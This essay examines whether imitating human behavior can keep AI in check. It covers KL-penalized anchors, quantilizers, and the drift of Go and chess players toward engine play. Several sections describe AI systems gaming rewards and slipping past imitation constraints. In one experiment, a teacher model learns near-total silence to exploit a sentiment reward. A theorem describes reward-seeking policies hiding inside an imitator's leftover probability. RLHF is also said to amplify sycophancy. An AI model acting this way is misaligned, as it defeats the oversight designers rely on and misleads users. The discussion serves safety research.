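# Human behavior that drifts toward AI, and whether imitating humans can still keep AI in check

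## Why is human behavior used as a check on AI, and what could undermine it?

AI developers and researchers use human behavior as a standard of comparison in two ways. Some train an AI system to pursue a goal while keeping it close to what people do in the same situations, reasoning that a system that stays near ordinary human conduct is unlikely to do anything very harmful. Others measure how often a finished system's choices match people's and treat a high rate as a sign that the system is human-like. The first practice is common in language models, the systems behind chatbots. As Cohen, Bengio and colleagues explain in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), developers first train a model purely to predict text, then train it further to earn rewards, with a penalty for moving far from the original model.

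Both practices assume that the AI did not help shape the human behavior they rely on. For a long time people had little reason to doubt this. Now many people study, consult and copy AI systems. In a few fields the systems are far better than any person, which gives people good reason to copy them.

### Policies, imitation and distance

A policy is a rule that gives, for each situation, the probability of each possible action. For a driver at a four-way stop where another car has arrived first, the policy might be "wait 99% of the time, go 1% of the time". A researcher with enough records of what drivers did can estimate such a rule, even though people don't consult one.

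Imitation learning estimates human behavior by training a model on records of human decisions to predict what a person would do in each situation. The trained model is itself a policy. One example is Maia, a family of chess models that *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu et al., 2021) used as a starting point. Each of the three Maia models used in the paper had learned from roughly 10 million online games between players of similar skill. The human reference is the distribution of human behavior that such a model copies, or that a researcher compares an AI against.

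To hold an AI near people, or to measure how far away it is, one needs a distance between policies. The usual choice is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). Write π for the AI's policy and τ for the human one. In a given situation,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)=\sum_{a}\pi(a)\,\log_2\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

where the sum runs over the possible actions *a*. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. It is zero when the two policies are identical.

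Suppose that at the four-way stop, people wait 99% of the time and an AI waits only half the time. The "wait" term is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99), or about −0.49, and the "go" term is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01), or about 2.82. The divergence is therefore about 2.33 bits, and it is large because the AI often goes when people almost never do. If the policies were swapped, so that people went half the time and the AI only 1% of the time, the divergence would be about 0.92 bits, and it could not exceed 1 bit even if the AI never went. This asymmetry makes the measure attractive for safety, because it penalizes an AI much more for adopting a behavior that people avoid than for dropping a common human habit. If the AI does something people never do, the divergence is infinite.

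Cohen and colleagues also explain the KL divergence in terms of an observer who does not know whether a person or the AI is in control. When it is the AI, the KL divergence is the average amount of evidence for the AI that the observer gains by watching. One bit doubles the odds that the AI is in control, so 2.33 bits multiply them by about five. The bits add up over a series of decisions, so an AI can differ only slightly from people at each step and still end up far from them over a long task.

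An imitation anchor is a policy trained to copy human behavior, and a penalty or limit keeps another AI's behavior close to it. Jacob and colleagues built one for the board game Diplomacy. Their program maximizes its expected reward minus λ times its KL divergence from the anchor. The designer sets λ, and a larger value keeps the program closer to human play but gives it less freedom to pursue reward. A designer can also set a hard limit, as in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), where a robot's policy must stay within a fixed KL divergence of a human reference policy in every state.

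A reward is added to imitation mostly because models that only copy people tend to be weaker than the people they copy. Jacob and colleagues rate the strongest Maia model hundreds of points below the players it imitates, except in very fast games. The reward makes up for this weakness, and the anchor is meant to keep the search for reward from producing behavior no person would choose.

A human-likeness score is any number that measures how closely an AI's behavior matches human behavior. The simplest one in games is the share of human moves that the AI predicts correctly. Jacob and colleagues trained a Go model on professional games from 1900 through 2014 and tested it on games from 2015 and 2016. Its first guess matched the professional's move 57.8% of the time. In chess, the Maia models correctly predicted between 51% and 53% of moves by players at the skill level they were trained on.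 Two strong players often choose different moves in the same position, so even a perfect model of human play would score well below 100%, and these figures shouldn't be read as percentages of humanness.

### What makes people an attractive reference

People rarely take catastrophic actions, at least in the settings where developers collect data. Given the lopsidedness of the KL divergence, an AI held close to people will then rarely take those actions either. Cohen and colleagues are careful about how much trust this requires. The humans need not be wise, or good in every respect. They only have to be reliable at avoiding the particular outcomes that the designer fears. (A model of people can be wrong about people, and Cohen and colleagues show that a capable AI can exploit the gap.)

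Human behavior is also easier for other humans to understand and plan around. Jacob and colleagues give the four-way stop as one example, where a self-driving car has to follow human drivers' conventions, and a cleverer arrangement that cars worked out by practicing against each other would be useless or dangerous. They add that strong game programs trained without human examples often play in ways that people find hard to follow, even when they can query the program's analysis move by move.

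Using human behavior as a check on AI can discourage good actions that people would rarely take. In the second game of the 2016 Go match between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's 37th move astonished the commentators, who almost all thought no human would play it. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) reports that AlphaGo's engineers looked into the algorithm and found an estimated 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have chosen the move. Lee thought for more than 12 minutes before replying and went on to lose. A strict anchor to human behavior would have discouraged move 37 as strongly as an equally rare blunder, because it penalizes moves for being unlike human play, whether or not they are harmful.

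The remaining reason to check AI against human behavior is that the human behavior came first. Centuries of Go games and most of the text used to train the first chatbots existed before the systems people now want to check. An AI could be compared with these records much as an accountant's figures can be compared with receipts that somebody else wrote.

### Two kinds of independence

The word "independent" covers two properties here, and a human reference can have either one without the other.

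Source independence means that the AI being checked did not shape the human reference. Professional Go games from 1990 are source-independent of any modern program, but games by a player who spent last year memorizing a program's most frequent openings are not source-independent of that program. The condition only rules out influence from the AI on the human reference. An AI can learn from older human records without removing their source independence, since imitation learning could not work otherwise.

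Error independence means that humans and the AI tend to make mistakes on different cases, so one can catch the other's mistakes. Suppose an AI misjudges 10% of cases and a human reviewer misjudges 20%. If their errors are unrelated, the reviewer judges four out of five of the AI's mistakes correctly and can flag them. If the AI's mistakes all fall among the cases that the reviewer gets wrong in the same way, the reviewer catches none of them, even though both error rates are unchanged.

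Source independence and error independence can each exist without the other. An AI trained on old human games can inherit the players' blind spots. The games keep their source independence, but the people who played them can't help catch those particular errors. A professional who has learned a great deal from a program may still notice when it misreads an unusual position. Losing source independence is therefore a reason to worry about error independence and test for it, but it doesn't prove that error independence has been lost.

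### Why Go and chess

To find out whether people are changing in response to AI, a researcher needs a record of human decisions from before and after the AI arrived. Most fields have no such record. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, note that most individual decisions go unrecorded and that AI usually enters a field gradually. These problems are much smaller in Go and chess, so they are the best places to measure drift, which here means any change over time in the human behavior used as a reference, whether or not it is toward the AI.

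In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones do not move once placed, but a player captures enemy stones by filling every empty point next to them. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins, and White receives some extra points because Black moves first. A weaker player can start with extra stones, called a handicap. In chess, each side has sixteen pieces on an 8-by-8 board and wins by attacking the enemy king so that it cannot escape. Many games between strong players end in draws. In both games, the players can see everything and there are no dice, so a move depends almost entirely on judgment. Players and organizers record the moves, and large databases store them.

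A program that plays Go or chess is called an engine. For any position, it can recommend a move and estimate who is winning, which lets researchers grade millions of human moves. The best engines are far stronger than any human. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat the engine KataGo by two games to one, but with a two-stone handicap in his favor. According to *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, Shin had five hours plus a short overtime in the deciding game, while KataGo had to make each move within 20 seconds. Even so, most observers had expected Shin to lose. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), a course that reviews the games, explains that the handicap was needed because people can no longer compete with the best engines on even terms. In chess, the engine Stockfish has an estimated rating of about 3650 on a list for computers,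 while no human has reached 2900 on the scale for people. The two scales do not line up exactly, but even a 400-point gap means the stronger side is expected to score about ten times as much as the weaker side.

Three dates matter most for the measurements:

- **March 2016:** AlphaGo, from the company DeepMind, beats Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul. Lee had won 18 world titles, by Google DeepMind's count. Players could study AlphaGo's games, but DeepMind did not release the program.
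- **October 2017:** Leela Zero, a free Go engine by the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto, opens to the public. It started with only the rules and grew strong over the following months, after which anyone with a good computer could ask a superhuman engine about their own games.
- **September 2020:** Stockfish 12 adds a neural network to its evaluation of chess positions, which had until then rested on concepts that human experts wrote by hand. The Stockfish team's release note reports that in a match against version 11 it typically wins at least ten times more game pairs than it loses.

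The arrival of superhuman Go engines provides a cleaner experiment than the 2020 release of the chess engine Stockfish 12. Shin and colleagues treat the arrival of the Go engines as a series of events across 2016 and 2017, a short period within the 71 years of games they studied. In chess, Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Stockfish 12 sharply changed what players could learn from an engine, but by 2020 they had had very strong engines for well over a decade, so no chess engine released after 2016 could be their first encounter with one.

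Go researchers usually measure the quality of play with KataGo, a free, open-source engine. Shin and colleagues used it to grade more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, simulating 10,000 continuations for each. This is a sensible method when no human referee is good enough, but if KataGo misjudges some kind of position, a player who has picked up the same misjudgment from an engine gets a good grade for it. An engine can therefore show that people agree with engines more than they used to, but it is poor at finding the mistakes that people and engines share.

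### When people learn from the AI

Go players do study engines. Lee (2024), in *8 years later*, describes players around the world using AlphaGo to search for new moves and strategies, and Shin and colleagues found that professionals' decisions improved markedly after the engines arrived. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that professionals now train daily with programs such as KataGo, and that Shin Jin-seo's moves match the AI's choices more than 37% of the time. The 37% figure does not show drift on its own, because about 40% of professional moves already matched the engine's best choice in Shin and colleagues' data, most of it from before AlphaGo. The two percentages may rest on different moves and settings, so only a comparison over time, using one method throughout, can show drift.

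Move 37 illustrates how drift could affect a human reference. Suppose an engine always plays a certain move in a certain position, and people play it one time in 10,000. The KL divergence there is about 13.3 bits, so by any anchor or human-likeness score, the engine is very far from human. If players then study the engine's games and come to play the move one time in four, the divergence falls to 2 bits. The engine hasn't changed and still has whatever flaws it had, but an anchor retrained on recent games would now hardly penalize the move, and the engine's human-likeness score would go up.

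The divergence is 2 bits regardless of why the players adopted the move. If they examined it, tried to refute it and adopted it because it was good, their agreement has some value as a second opinion. If they took it on trust, their games only repeat the engine's own choice, and closeness to those games is no evidence that the choice was sound.

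## What does holding an AI close to human behavior guarantee?

Holding an AI close to human behavior limits how much more often than people it does any given thing. If people do a harmful thing one time in a million, this limit might keep the AI's rate below one in ten thousand. It doesn't guarantee that the AI will be safer than people.

The method determines how tightly the AI is held to human behavior. For game programs and language models, designers usually subtract from the reward a penalty for departing from what people do. A proposal called the quantilizer instead picks at random among the better things a person might do. Both methods rely on a model of people, and this weakness would remain even if people never changed.

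### Reward minus distance

The algorithm behind Jacob and colleagues' Diplomacy program is called piKL. It looks for the policy π that maximizes

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a)\;-\;\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$$

where *Q(a)* is the estimated reward from action *a*, τ is the human anchor and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithms here are natural ones, so the divergence comes out in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

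At the best policy, shifting a sliver of probability from one action to another cannot raise the total, so every action must have the same marginal value. For action *a* that value is *Q(a)* − λ(ln(π(a)/τ(a)) + 1). Setting it equal to a constant and solving for π(a), as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) does for language models, gives

$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}}{Z}$$

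where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The program starts from the human probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's value.

Suppose a Go move that people play one time in 10,000, like AlphaGo's move 37, raises the chance of winning by five percentage points over every alternative. The program plays it about 1.5% of the time with λ = 0.01 and about 69% of the time with λ = 0.005. A move that people never play has zero probability at any λ, because the formula multiplies zero by a finite number.

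The formula also means that no action can become more than exp(*R*/λ) times as likely as it is among people, where *R* is the gap between the best and worst possible rewards. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and λ is 0.1, this limit is about 22,000. If λ is 0.01, the limit has 44 digits, which is too large to constrain the AI in practice.

Jacob and colleagues tested anchored play in chess and Go using tree search. The program tries out continuations, spending more tries on moves that look strong or that the human model rates as likely. With only 50 tries per move, search raised the strongest Maia model's accuracy in predicting human chess moves from 53.2% to 54.3%. In Go, accuracy rose from 57.8% to 58.5%. The programs with search also won more than 85% of their games against the same models without it. Strong players plan ahead, which pure imitation captures poorly, so a little planning made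 the programs both stronger and more human-like.

Tree search holds a program to human play only loosely, though. Jacob and colleagues note that its implicit penalty runs in the opposite direction, from the human policy to the program's. A program could put half its probability on a move no person would play, divide the rest in the same proportions as people do, and have a divergence of one bit. Jacob and colleagues did not find the direction critical for their purposes, strength and prediction, but it would matter a great deal to someone using the anchor to rule out a disaster.

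Diplomacy, unlike chess and Go, tests whether a program can cooperate with its rivals. Seven players write their orders in secret and reveal them together, and a player usually needs rivals' support to make progress. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk and must infer each other's intentions from moves, so a program with unfamiliar habits gets little cooperation. At λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders as well as its anchor did and scored 1.4 times as much. At λ = 0.001, it beat search without an anchor by about 5% in score and about 6% in prediction accuracy.

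In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the method in training. Their program, Diplodocus, improved by playing against itself while a fixed model of human play constrained its choices. They ran 200 games in which one program faced six people who did not know which player it was. Two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26% of the points, compared with an equal share of about 14%, and both outscored every person who played more than two games. A program trained without human data averaged 13%. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best humans.

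Bakhtin and colleagues also trained a program that began as a copy of human play but had no penalty for departing from it. The program moved steadily away from human play during training, so starting there was not enough to keep it close.

The proven limit on divergence is too loose to explain these results. Jacob and colleagues prove that piKL's divergence from its anchor settles at or below roughly *D*/λ, where *D* is the largest possible reward. After the first turn, Diplodocus chose its own moves with λ = 0.0001. A Diplomacy score cannot exceed 1, so the theorem allows a divergence of about 10,000 nats, which is no limit in practice. Bakhtin and colleagues observed that training with the anchor kept the program good at predicting people, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

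The penalty works as a safety guarantee only if the anchor gives a very low probability to whatever the designer fears and λ is large compared with the rewards at stake.

### The same penalty in language models

Language-model developers use the same formula with whole responses in place of moves, and usually write β for λ. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for the penalty: a language model trained only to maximize the learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors.

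The reference is often a model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers, so staying close to it means staying close to a trained assistant, whose behavior differs from ordinary human behavior. The formula also rules out anything people never do, but this ban is weaker in practice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that language models rarely give any word a probability of exactly zero, although the probability of a long passage can be extremely small. Training can therefore make a very unlikely passage more likely, which would be impossible if its probability were zero.

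The penalty also does little against faults that are common in the reference. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives how much the ideal anchored policy changes any trait *g* of a response, such as whether it flatters the user. In the notation used above,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\tau}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\tau}\!\left(g,\;e^{r/\lambda}\right)}{Z}$$

where *r* is the reward and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the trait and high rewards tend to occur together in the reference. Suppose the reference model flatters in 10% of its responses, and flattery earns one extra point of reward. With λ = 0.5, the anchored model flatters about 45% of the time.

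In 2025 and 2026, many developers dropped the penalty when training reasoning models, which earn rewards for answers that a program can often check. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on one family of these models, states that dropping the penalty is common practice and caused neither over-optimization nor instability. *GLM-5* (2026) removed it from reasoning training to speed up improvement. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a smaller model, left it out because the reference model would not fit in memory beside the model being trained.

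The penalty's effect on test scores can be small. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) reports that a model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 53.4% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks with the penalty and 54.0% without it. This makes sense if the penalty mainly protects against a reward model's mistakes, since a program that checks mathematical answers makes fewer mistakes to exploit.

Other developers kept the penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes varying its strength by subject, with a weak penalty or none for mathematics. *APO* (2025) found that a model trained without the penalty learned faster at first on reasoning tasks but did worse on general benchmarks, apparently because it forgot earlier knowledge. In November 2026, *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) still built on the penalized objective and cited work on both sides of the question.

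Even where the penalty is kept, it often ties the model to something other than human behavior. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) recommends occasionally resetting the reference to a recent copy of the model in training, because otherwise the penalty comes to dominate and learning stalls. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does the same at fixed intervals, and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses a running average of the model's own versions. These references limit how fast a model changes but not how far it can end up from where it started, because the reference moves with the model.

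*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training more than ten specialist models, for mathematics, coding and other fields, and then training the final model to minimize its KL divergence from those specialists, so AI teachers served as the reference. By September 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) described fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and this kind of distillation as the standard recipe. *GLM-5* also distills from its own earlier versions, but its developers added responses by human experts as examples of style because they had noticed that training on AI responses alone produces verbose and formulaic writing.

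In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that a KL penalty kept all cutting-edge language models close to a model that purely predicts text. Many published training recipes no longer fit that description. Makers of closed models may do something different, but a developer's use of reinforcement learning with a KL term doesn't by itself show that a current chatbot is kept close to human behavior.

### Choosing at random from the better human actions

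Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilization, a way to do better than people without searching for the single best action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the idea. The designer starts with the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely a person is to take them, and ranks them by expected usefulness. The quantilizer keeps the highest-ranked actions, up to a fraction *q* of the total human probability, and picks one of them at random, in proportion to the human probabilities.

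Suppose an AI has to make money on the stock market, and there are 1,000 trades that human traders are equally likely to make. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 picks one of the ten most promising. An AI that maximized profit might use a strategy that no trader would think of and crash the market.

The bound on harm follows in two steps. The quantilizer gives each action it keeps 1/*q* times its human probability, and gives every other action zero. So for every action, its probability *P(a)* is at most τ(a)/*q*. Now let *c(a)* be the harm from action *a*, which may be zero but never negative. Multiplying both sides by *c(a)* and adding up over all actions gives

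$$\sum_a P(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a \tau(a)\,c(a)$$

The expected harm is at most 1/*q* times what it would be if a person were choosing, which is ten times for *q* = 0.1 and a hundred times for *q* = 0.01. The worst case occurs when all the harmful actions look useful enough to land in the top fraction. The designer does not need to know which actions are harmful, because the bound holds for every possible *c*.

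A hard limit on KL divergence gives much weaker protection against rare disasters than a quantilizer does. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 has a divergence of about 6.6 bits from the human reference. If people cause some disaster one time in a million, the quantilizer causes it at most one time in 10,000. But another policy with the same divergence could cause it about 38% of the time while otherwise behaving exactly like a person, because KL divergence is an average, and limiting it still allows one rare action to become far more likely.

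A commenter on the LessWrong page *explained simply quantilizers* argues that language-model training already kept policies near a reference, so Taylor's more important contribution was to show what to do when a designer has a policy known to be safe but knows nothing about harm except that it is never negative. No other method does better in that situation. As *when to use quantilization* explains, the quantilizer gets the most expected usefulness for any given ceiling on how much more likely an action may become. When *q* = 1, the quantilizer is the same as plain imitation.

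The guarantee assumes that the expected harm from human actions is still tolerable when multiplied by 1/*q*. For an action that could kill millions of people, a human rate of one in a million may be too high once multiplied by a hundred.

The guarantee also assumes that anything the usefulness score leaves out can only be harmful. Ordinary human actions often have large side effects, good and bad, that roughly cancel. A quantilizer selects actions by their score alone, so it could keep or increase the bad side effects while losing the good ones that balanced them. MIRI's summary lists this among the cases where quantilizers behave poorly.

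The guarantee also weakens over repeated decisions. Suppose a disaster requires ten particular choices in a row, each harmless by itself. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 can make each choice ten times as likely as a person would, which makes the whole sequence up to ten billion times as likely. Quantilizing once over complete plans would limit the factor to ten, but the designer would then need to estimate how often people carry out each complete plan, which is far harder than estimating how often they make single choices.

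### A model of a person is not the person

All of these limits are relative to the anchor, which is only a model of people. An AI that stays close to the anchor can still be far from people, even if the anchor is close to them. Ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality, so if two towns are each within five miles of a third, they are within ten miles of each other. Cohen and colleagues show that the KL divergence violates this rule as badly as possible.

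In their example, a trusted person always places a coin tails up, and a model of that person gives heads a 1% chance. The divergence from the person to the model is log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.015 bits, so the model looks very accurate. An AI that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model. But 1% of the time it places the coin heads up, which the person never does, so its divergence from the person is infinite. It would still be infinite if the model gave heads a much smaller chance, as long as that chance wasn't zero.

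Training a model to predict people keeps only the first of these divergences small. It heavily penalizes the model for giving a low probability to something people did, but barely penalizes it for leaving a little probability on things people would never do. Records of what people did also contain few direct signs of what they would have refused to do. A reward-seeking AI can then exploit that leftover probability.

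More data shrinks the leftovers extremely slowly in new situations, according to Cohen and colleagues' main theorem. The theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how the person behaves, gives simpler hypotheses more weight, and updates on what the person does.

Suppose something happens for the first time. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, the event is that the AI's next action is likely to send an email to the White House. For every hypothesis about the person, there is another that makes identical predictions up to that moment and then predicts reward-seeking actions, so past data cannot distinguish the two. The second hypothesis is a slightly longer program and so starts with less weight, but only by a factor that depends on the extra length.

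If the twins need 20 extra bits of code, they get at least about a millionth as much weight as the originals. A reward-seeking policy can then take over after the new event with a total divergence of about 20 bits, however long it goes on acting. This total depends on how simply one can describe the reward, the event and a few technical quantities, not on how decent the people were. A designer who allows more than 20 bits of divergence over the AI's lifetime therefore cannot rule the policy out.

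More data helps only because it contains more of the simple events, so the simplest event that hasn't yet occurred takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Replacing the KL divergence with total variation distance, another common measure, does not help. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes. Under a limit on this distance, only reward-maximizing actions gain probability, even when the anchor is a perfect copy of a trusted person.

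### The silent teacher

No real system matches the theorem's idealized imitator, so Cohen and colleagues tested the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. In a written conversation, Mixtral wrote a student's lines and an AI in training wrote the teacher's. After each student reply, the AI received a reward based on how positive another program rated the reply. The anchor was Mixtral's prediction of how a teacher would continue the transcript.

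With an ordinary penalty for divergence, the reward outweighed the penalty once the AI found a good enough strategy, and a stronger penalty kept the AI from learning anything. The researchers instead set a hard limit of either 10 or 20 nats of divergence for a whole conversation of 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

The AI learned to say nothing. When the teacher was silent, the student tended to be silent too, and the rating program scored an empty reply as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. The AI used most of its budget near the start of the conversation to make the first few silences likely. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence on its own, so staying silent used almost none of the budget. With a budget of 20 nats, the AI also switched from double to single spacing to fit more exchanges into the conversation.

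If people do something with probability *p*, a policy that always does it has a divergence from people of at least ln(1/*p*). So if the AI were within 10 nats of human teachers, at least one conversation in about 22,000 would go like this one. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even that small a share of teachers would repeatedly respond to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. The AI was within 10 nats of the model, but they infer that it was further than that from the people whose writing the model had learned from, a distance they could not measure directly.

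They also had GPT-3.5 compare pairs of transcripts. It rated Mixtral's own teacher above the 10-nat AI 85% of the time and above the 20-nat AI 89% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, and so less budget per token, the 10-nat AI was silent about as often and the 20-nat AI was silent more often. Developers who watch only the average divergence per token could miss this kind of failure.

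The experiment covers only one reward and six trained AIs (Cohen and colleagues discarded a seventh, which had learned poorly), and the behavior it produced, a teacher staying silent, is at worst rude. It also doesn't test the theorem's assumption that reward-maximizing behavior is simple to describe, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to reward. The experiment does support the step that matters most for anchors, which is that a reward-seeking AI can find a simple behavior people would almost never show and adopt it with little penalty, because the model still gave that behavior a small probability.

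### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the usual imitator with one that is pessimistic about what people would do. It keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

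Suppose three hypotheses remain plausible, under which a driver at a four-way stop goes 0%, 1% or 20% of the time and otherwise waits. The pessimistic imitator goes 0% of the time, waits 80% of the time and asks for help 20% of the time. A standard imitator would average the three hypotheses and sometimes go.

If the set includes the true description of the person, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. Lowering the imitator's probabilities can only increase an AI's divergence from it, so an AI whose divergence from the imitator stays within a given limit is also within that limit of the person. The imitator gives zero probability to anything the person would never do, so an AI with a finite limit cannot do it. The AI must also be free to decline to act, since sometimes every action would exceed the limit.

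The guarantee requires the true description of the person to be among the AI's hypotheses from the start. The designer must also set the threshold for "plausible" low enough to keep that description under consideration, and a lower threshold makes the AI ask for help more often. The requests become rarer over time, since Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that the cubes of the request probabilities have a finite sum, even over infinite time. The probability of a request could, for example, fall like one over the square root of the number of decisions. The AI would then still ask about 1% of the time at its ten-thousandth decision and would never stop asking entirely.

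Nobody can run this imitator as defined, because it must track every computable hypothesis. A group of separately trained models could replace the full set of hypotheses, with the lowest probability that any of them assigns as the anchor. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every important way the person might behave. When they wrote, no leading language model had been trained on this principle, and they had no experimental results for it. The method also needs people available to answer, and it keeps the AI close to how those people behave at the time, including whatever they have learned from AI.

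## Did players' decisions change after superhuman engines appeared?

Professional Go players began choosing better opening moves in 2017, at least by engines' evaluations, once anyone could run a superhuman engine at home. In chess, players drew more often after 2020 than players with the same ratings had before, even though ratings hardly changed. None of the researchers had a record of who used an engine or how much, so the evidence that engines caused these changes comes from timing and from comparisons between people with more and less access to them.

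### Korean professionals with and without engines

In *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2021) analyzed 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020. For each position, they had the engine Leela Zero choose a move, then estimate the chance of winning after its own move and after the player's. They called the difference the Human-AI Gap. For example, if Leela Zero estimates a 52% chance of winning after its own move and 49% after the player's, the gap is three percentage points. The average gap was about 3.5 points.

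The gap between players' moves and Leela Zero's standard barely changed after AlphaGo's victory in 2016. After Leela Zero came out in October 2017, the gap clearly narrowed in each player's first 50 moves (roughly the first 100 stones of a game) but stayed about the same in later moves.

The three researchers think the delay came from what players could see. AlphaGo's published games showed only its moves, and professionals argued about the reasons for them. Display tools that other developers built for Leela Zero showed the moves it was considering, the win rate of each and the predicted continuation. Players could also try other moves and see how Leela Zero would punish them. The researchers describe this as access to the AI's reasoning. The timing fits, but there are simpler explanations. Players could now analyze any position, including those from their own games, and they had had 19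 more months to absorb AlphaGo's ideas.

Military service provides a comparison group. South Korean men must serve for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29. Players in the military mostly stayed on base, had no powerful computer and could enter at most one tournament a month. The gap shrank for players with full access to engines and stayed roughly flat for players who went without them for at least six months because of their service.

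*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), an earlier version of the study, estimated that after the open-source engines came out, the gap fell by 0.278 percentage points more for players with access than for those in the military, with a standard error of 0.094. Between AlphaGo's victory and Leela Zero's release, the difference was 0.076 points, well within the margin of error.

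Players in the military lose practice time and the company of other professionals as well as access to engines. To check whether these other losses alone could explain the result, the study compared players who served in 2015, before any superhuman engine existed, with players who did not. The difference was 0.081 points, with a margin of error of about 0.18, so service by itself probably doesn't have an effect as large as 0.278.

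The comparison with players in military service may measure more than the effect of lacking an engine. A player who entered the military in 2015 had little new to miss, but by 2018 professionals were learning new ideas from each other as well as from engines, and players on base were cut off from those conversations too. Whether players learned from engines directly or through each other, the engines changed how they play, which is enough to shift the human reference.

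### Seventy-one years of moves

The larger 2023 study by Shin and colleagues turns the same kind of gap, measured with KataGo, into a score. The Decision Quality Index of a move is

$$\text{DQI}=100-(w_{\text{engine}}-w_{\text{player}})$$

where the two *w*'s are KataGo's win rates, in percent, for its own choice and for the player's. A move that matches KataGo's scores 100, and one that gives up three percentage points scores 97. The researchers graded only the first 60 moves of each game, counting both players' moves together.

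The average quality of players' decisions improved comparatively little from 1950 to 2016, which surprised the researchers, and then rose sharply. The estimates adjust for differences between players, so the arrival of a more talented generation doesn't explain the rise.

They also measured how early players depart from previously recorded games. For each game, they found the first move that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game in the database. The Novelty Index is 60 minus that move's number, so a game that becomes new at move 10 scores 50. The index tends to fall over the years because games take longer to become new as the database grows, but it jumped after the engines arrived.

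A regression connects the two measures. Let *A* be 1 for moves made after the arrival of superhuman AI and 0 for earlier ones, and let *N* be 1 for the move that makes a game new and 0 for all others. With adjustments for the player and the move number,

$$\text{DQI}=\ldots+0.598\,A-0.608\,N+0.515\,(A\times N)$$

After superhuman engines appeared, ordinary moves improved by 0.598 points. Novel moves improved by a further 0.515 points, or about 1.1 in total. Before the engines, a novel move was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, and afterward it was only 0.09 points worse.

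The paper's title says AI improves decisions "by increasing novelty", but the regression can't show that. By this definition, each game has only one novel move among the roughly 60 the researchers graded. Even with their larger gain, novel moves account directly for only about 3% of the total improvement. Novelty may have helped indirectly, for example by leading to positions that players then handled better, but Shin and colleagues leave open whether it caused any of the gain.

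### Did players just memorize the engines' moves?

Shin and colleagues ran five tests of whether memorization could explain their results. This matters for error independence because a player who only memorizes an engine's moves gets a higher score without judging positions any better.

When the researchers removed every move that matched KataGo's first choice, the quality of the remaining moves still rose in much the same way. Quality also rose for moves 21 to 50. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence new to the database, so players could hardly have memorized the best reply to the whole board. Replies also improved when an opponent had just departed from KataGo's preferred line, at which point a memorized sequence should no longer help.

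The last two tests concerned novelty. Even the novel moves that differed from KataGo's choice came earlier in the game after superhuman engines arrived. The researchers also generated 600,000 moves from games that an engine played against itself, and added them to the database as if they dated from just before superhuman AI. If players had been copying new sequences from engines, many of those sequences would no longer have counted as new, but the trend hardly changed.

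In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, the competitive Go player tuesdaybornwhale objects that these tests measure the wrong kind of memorization. Go players memorize *joseki*, standard exchanges in one corner, rather than whole-board sequences, and early in a game the corners barely affect each other. In a practice game the post describes, the moves matched no game in an online database of 80,000 from move 7 on, yet through move 36 both players made only moves they had memorized for that part of the board.

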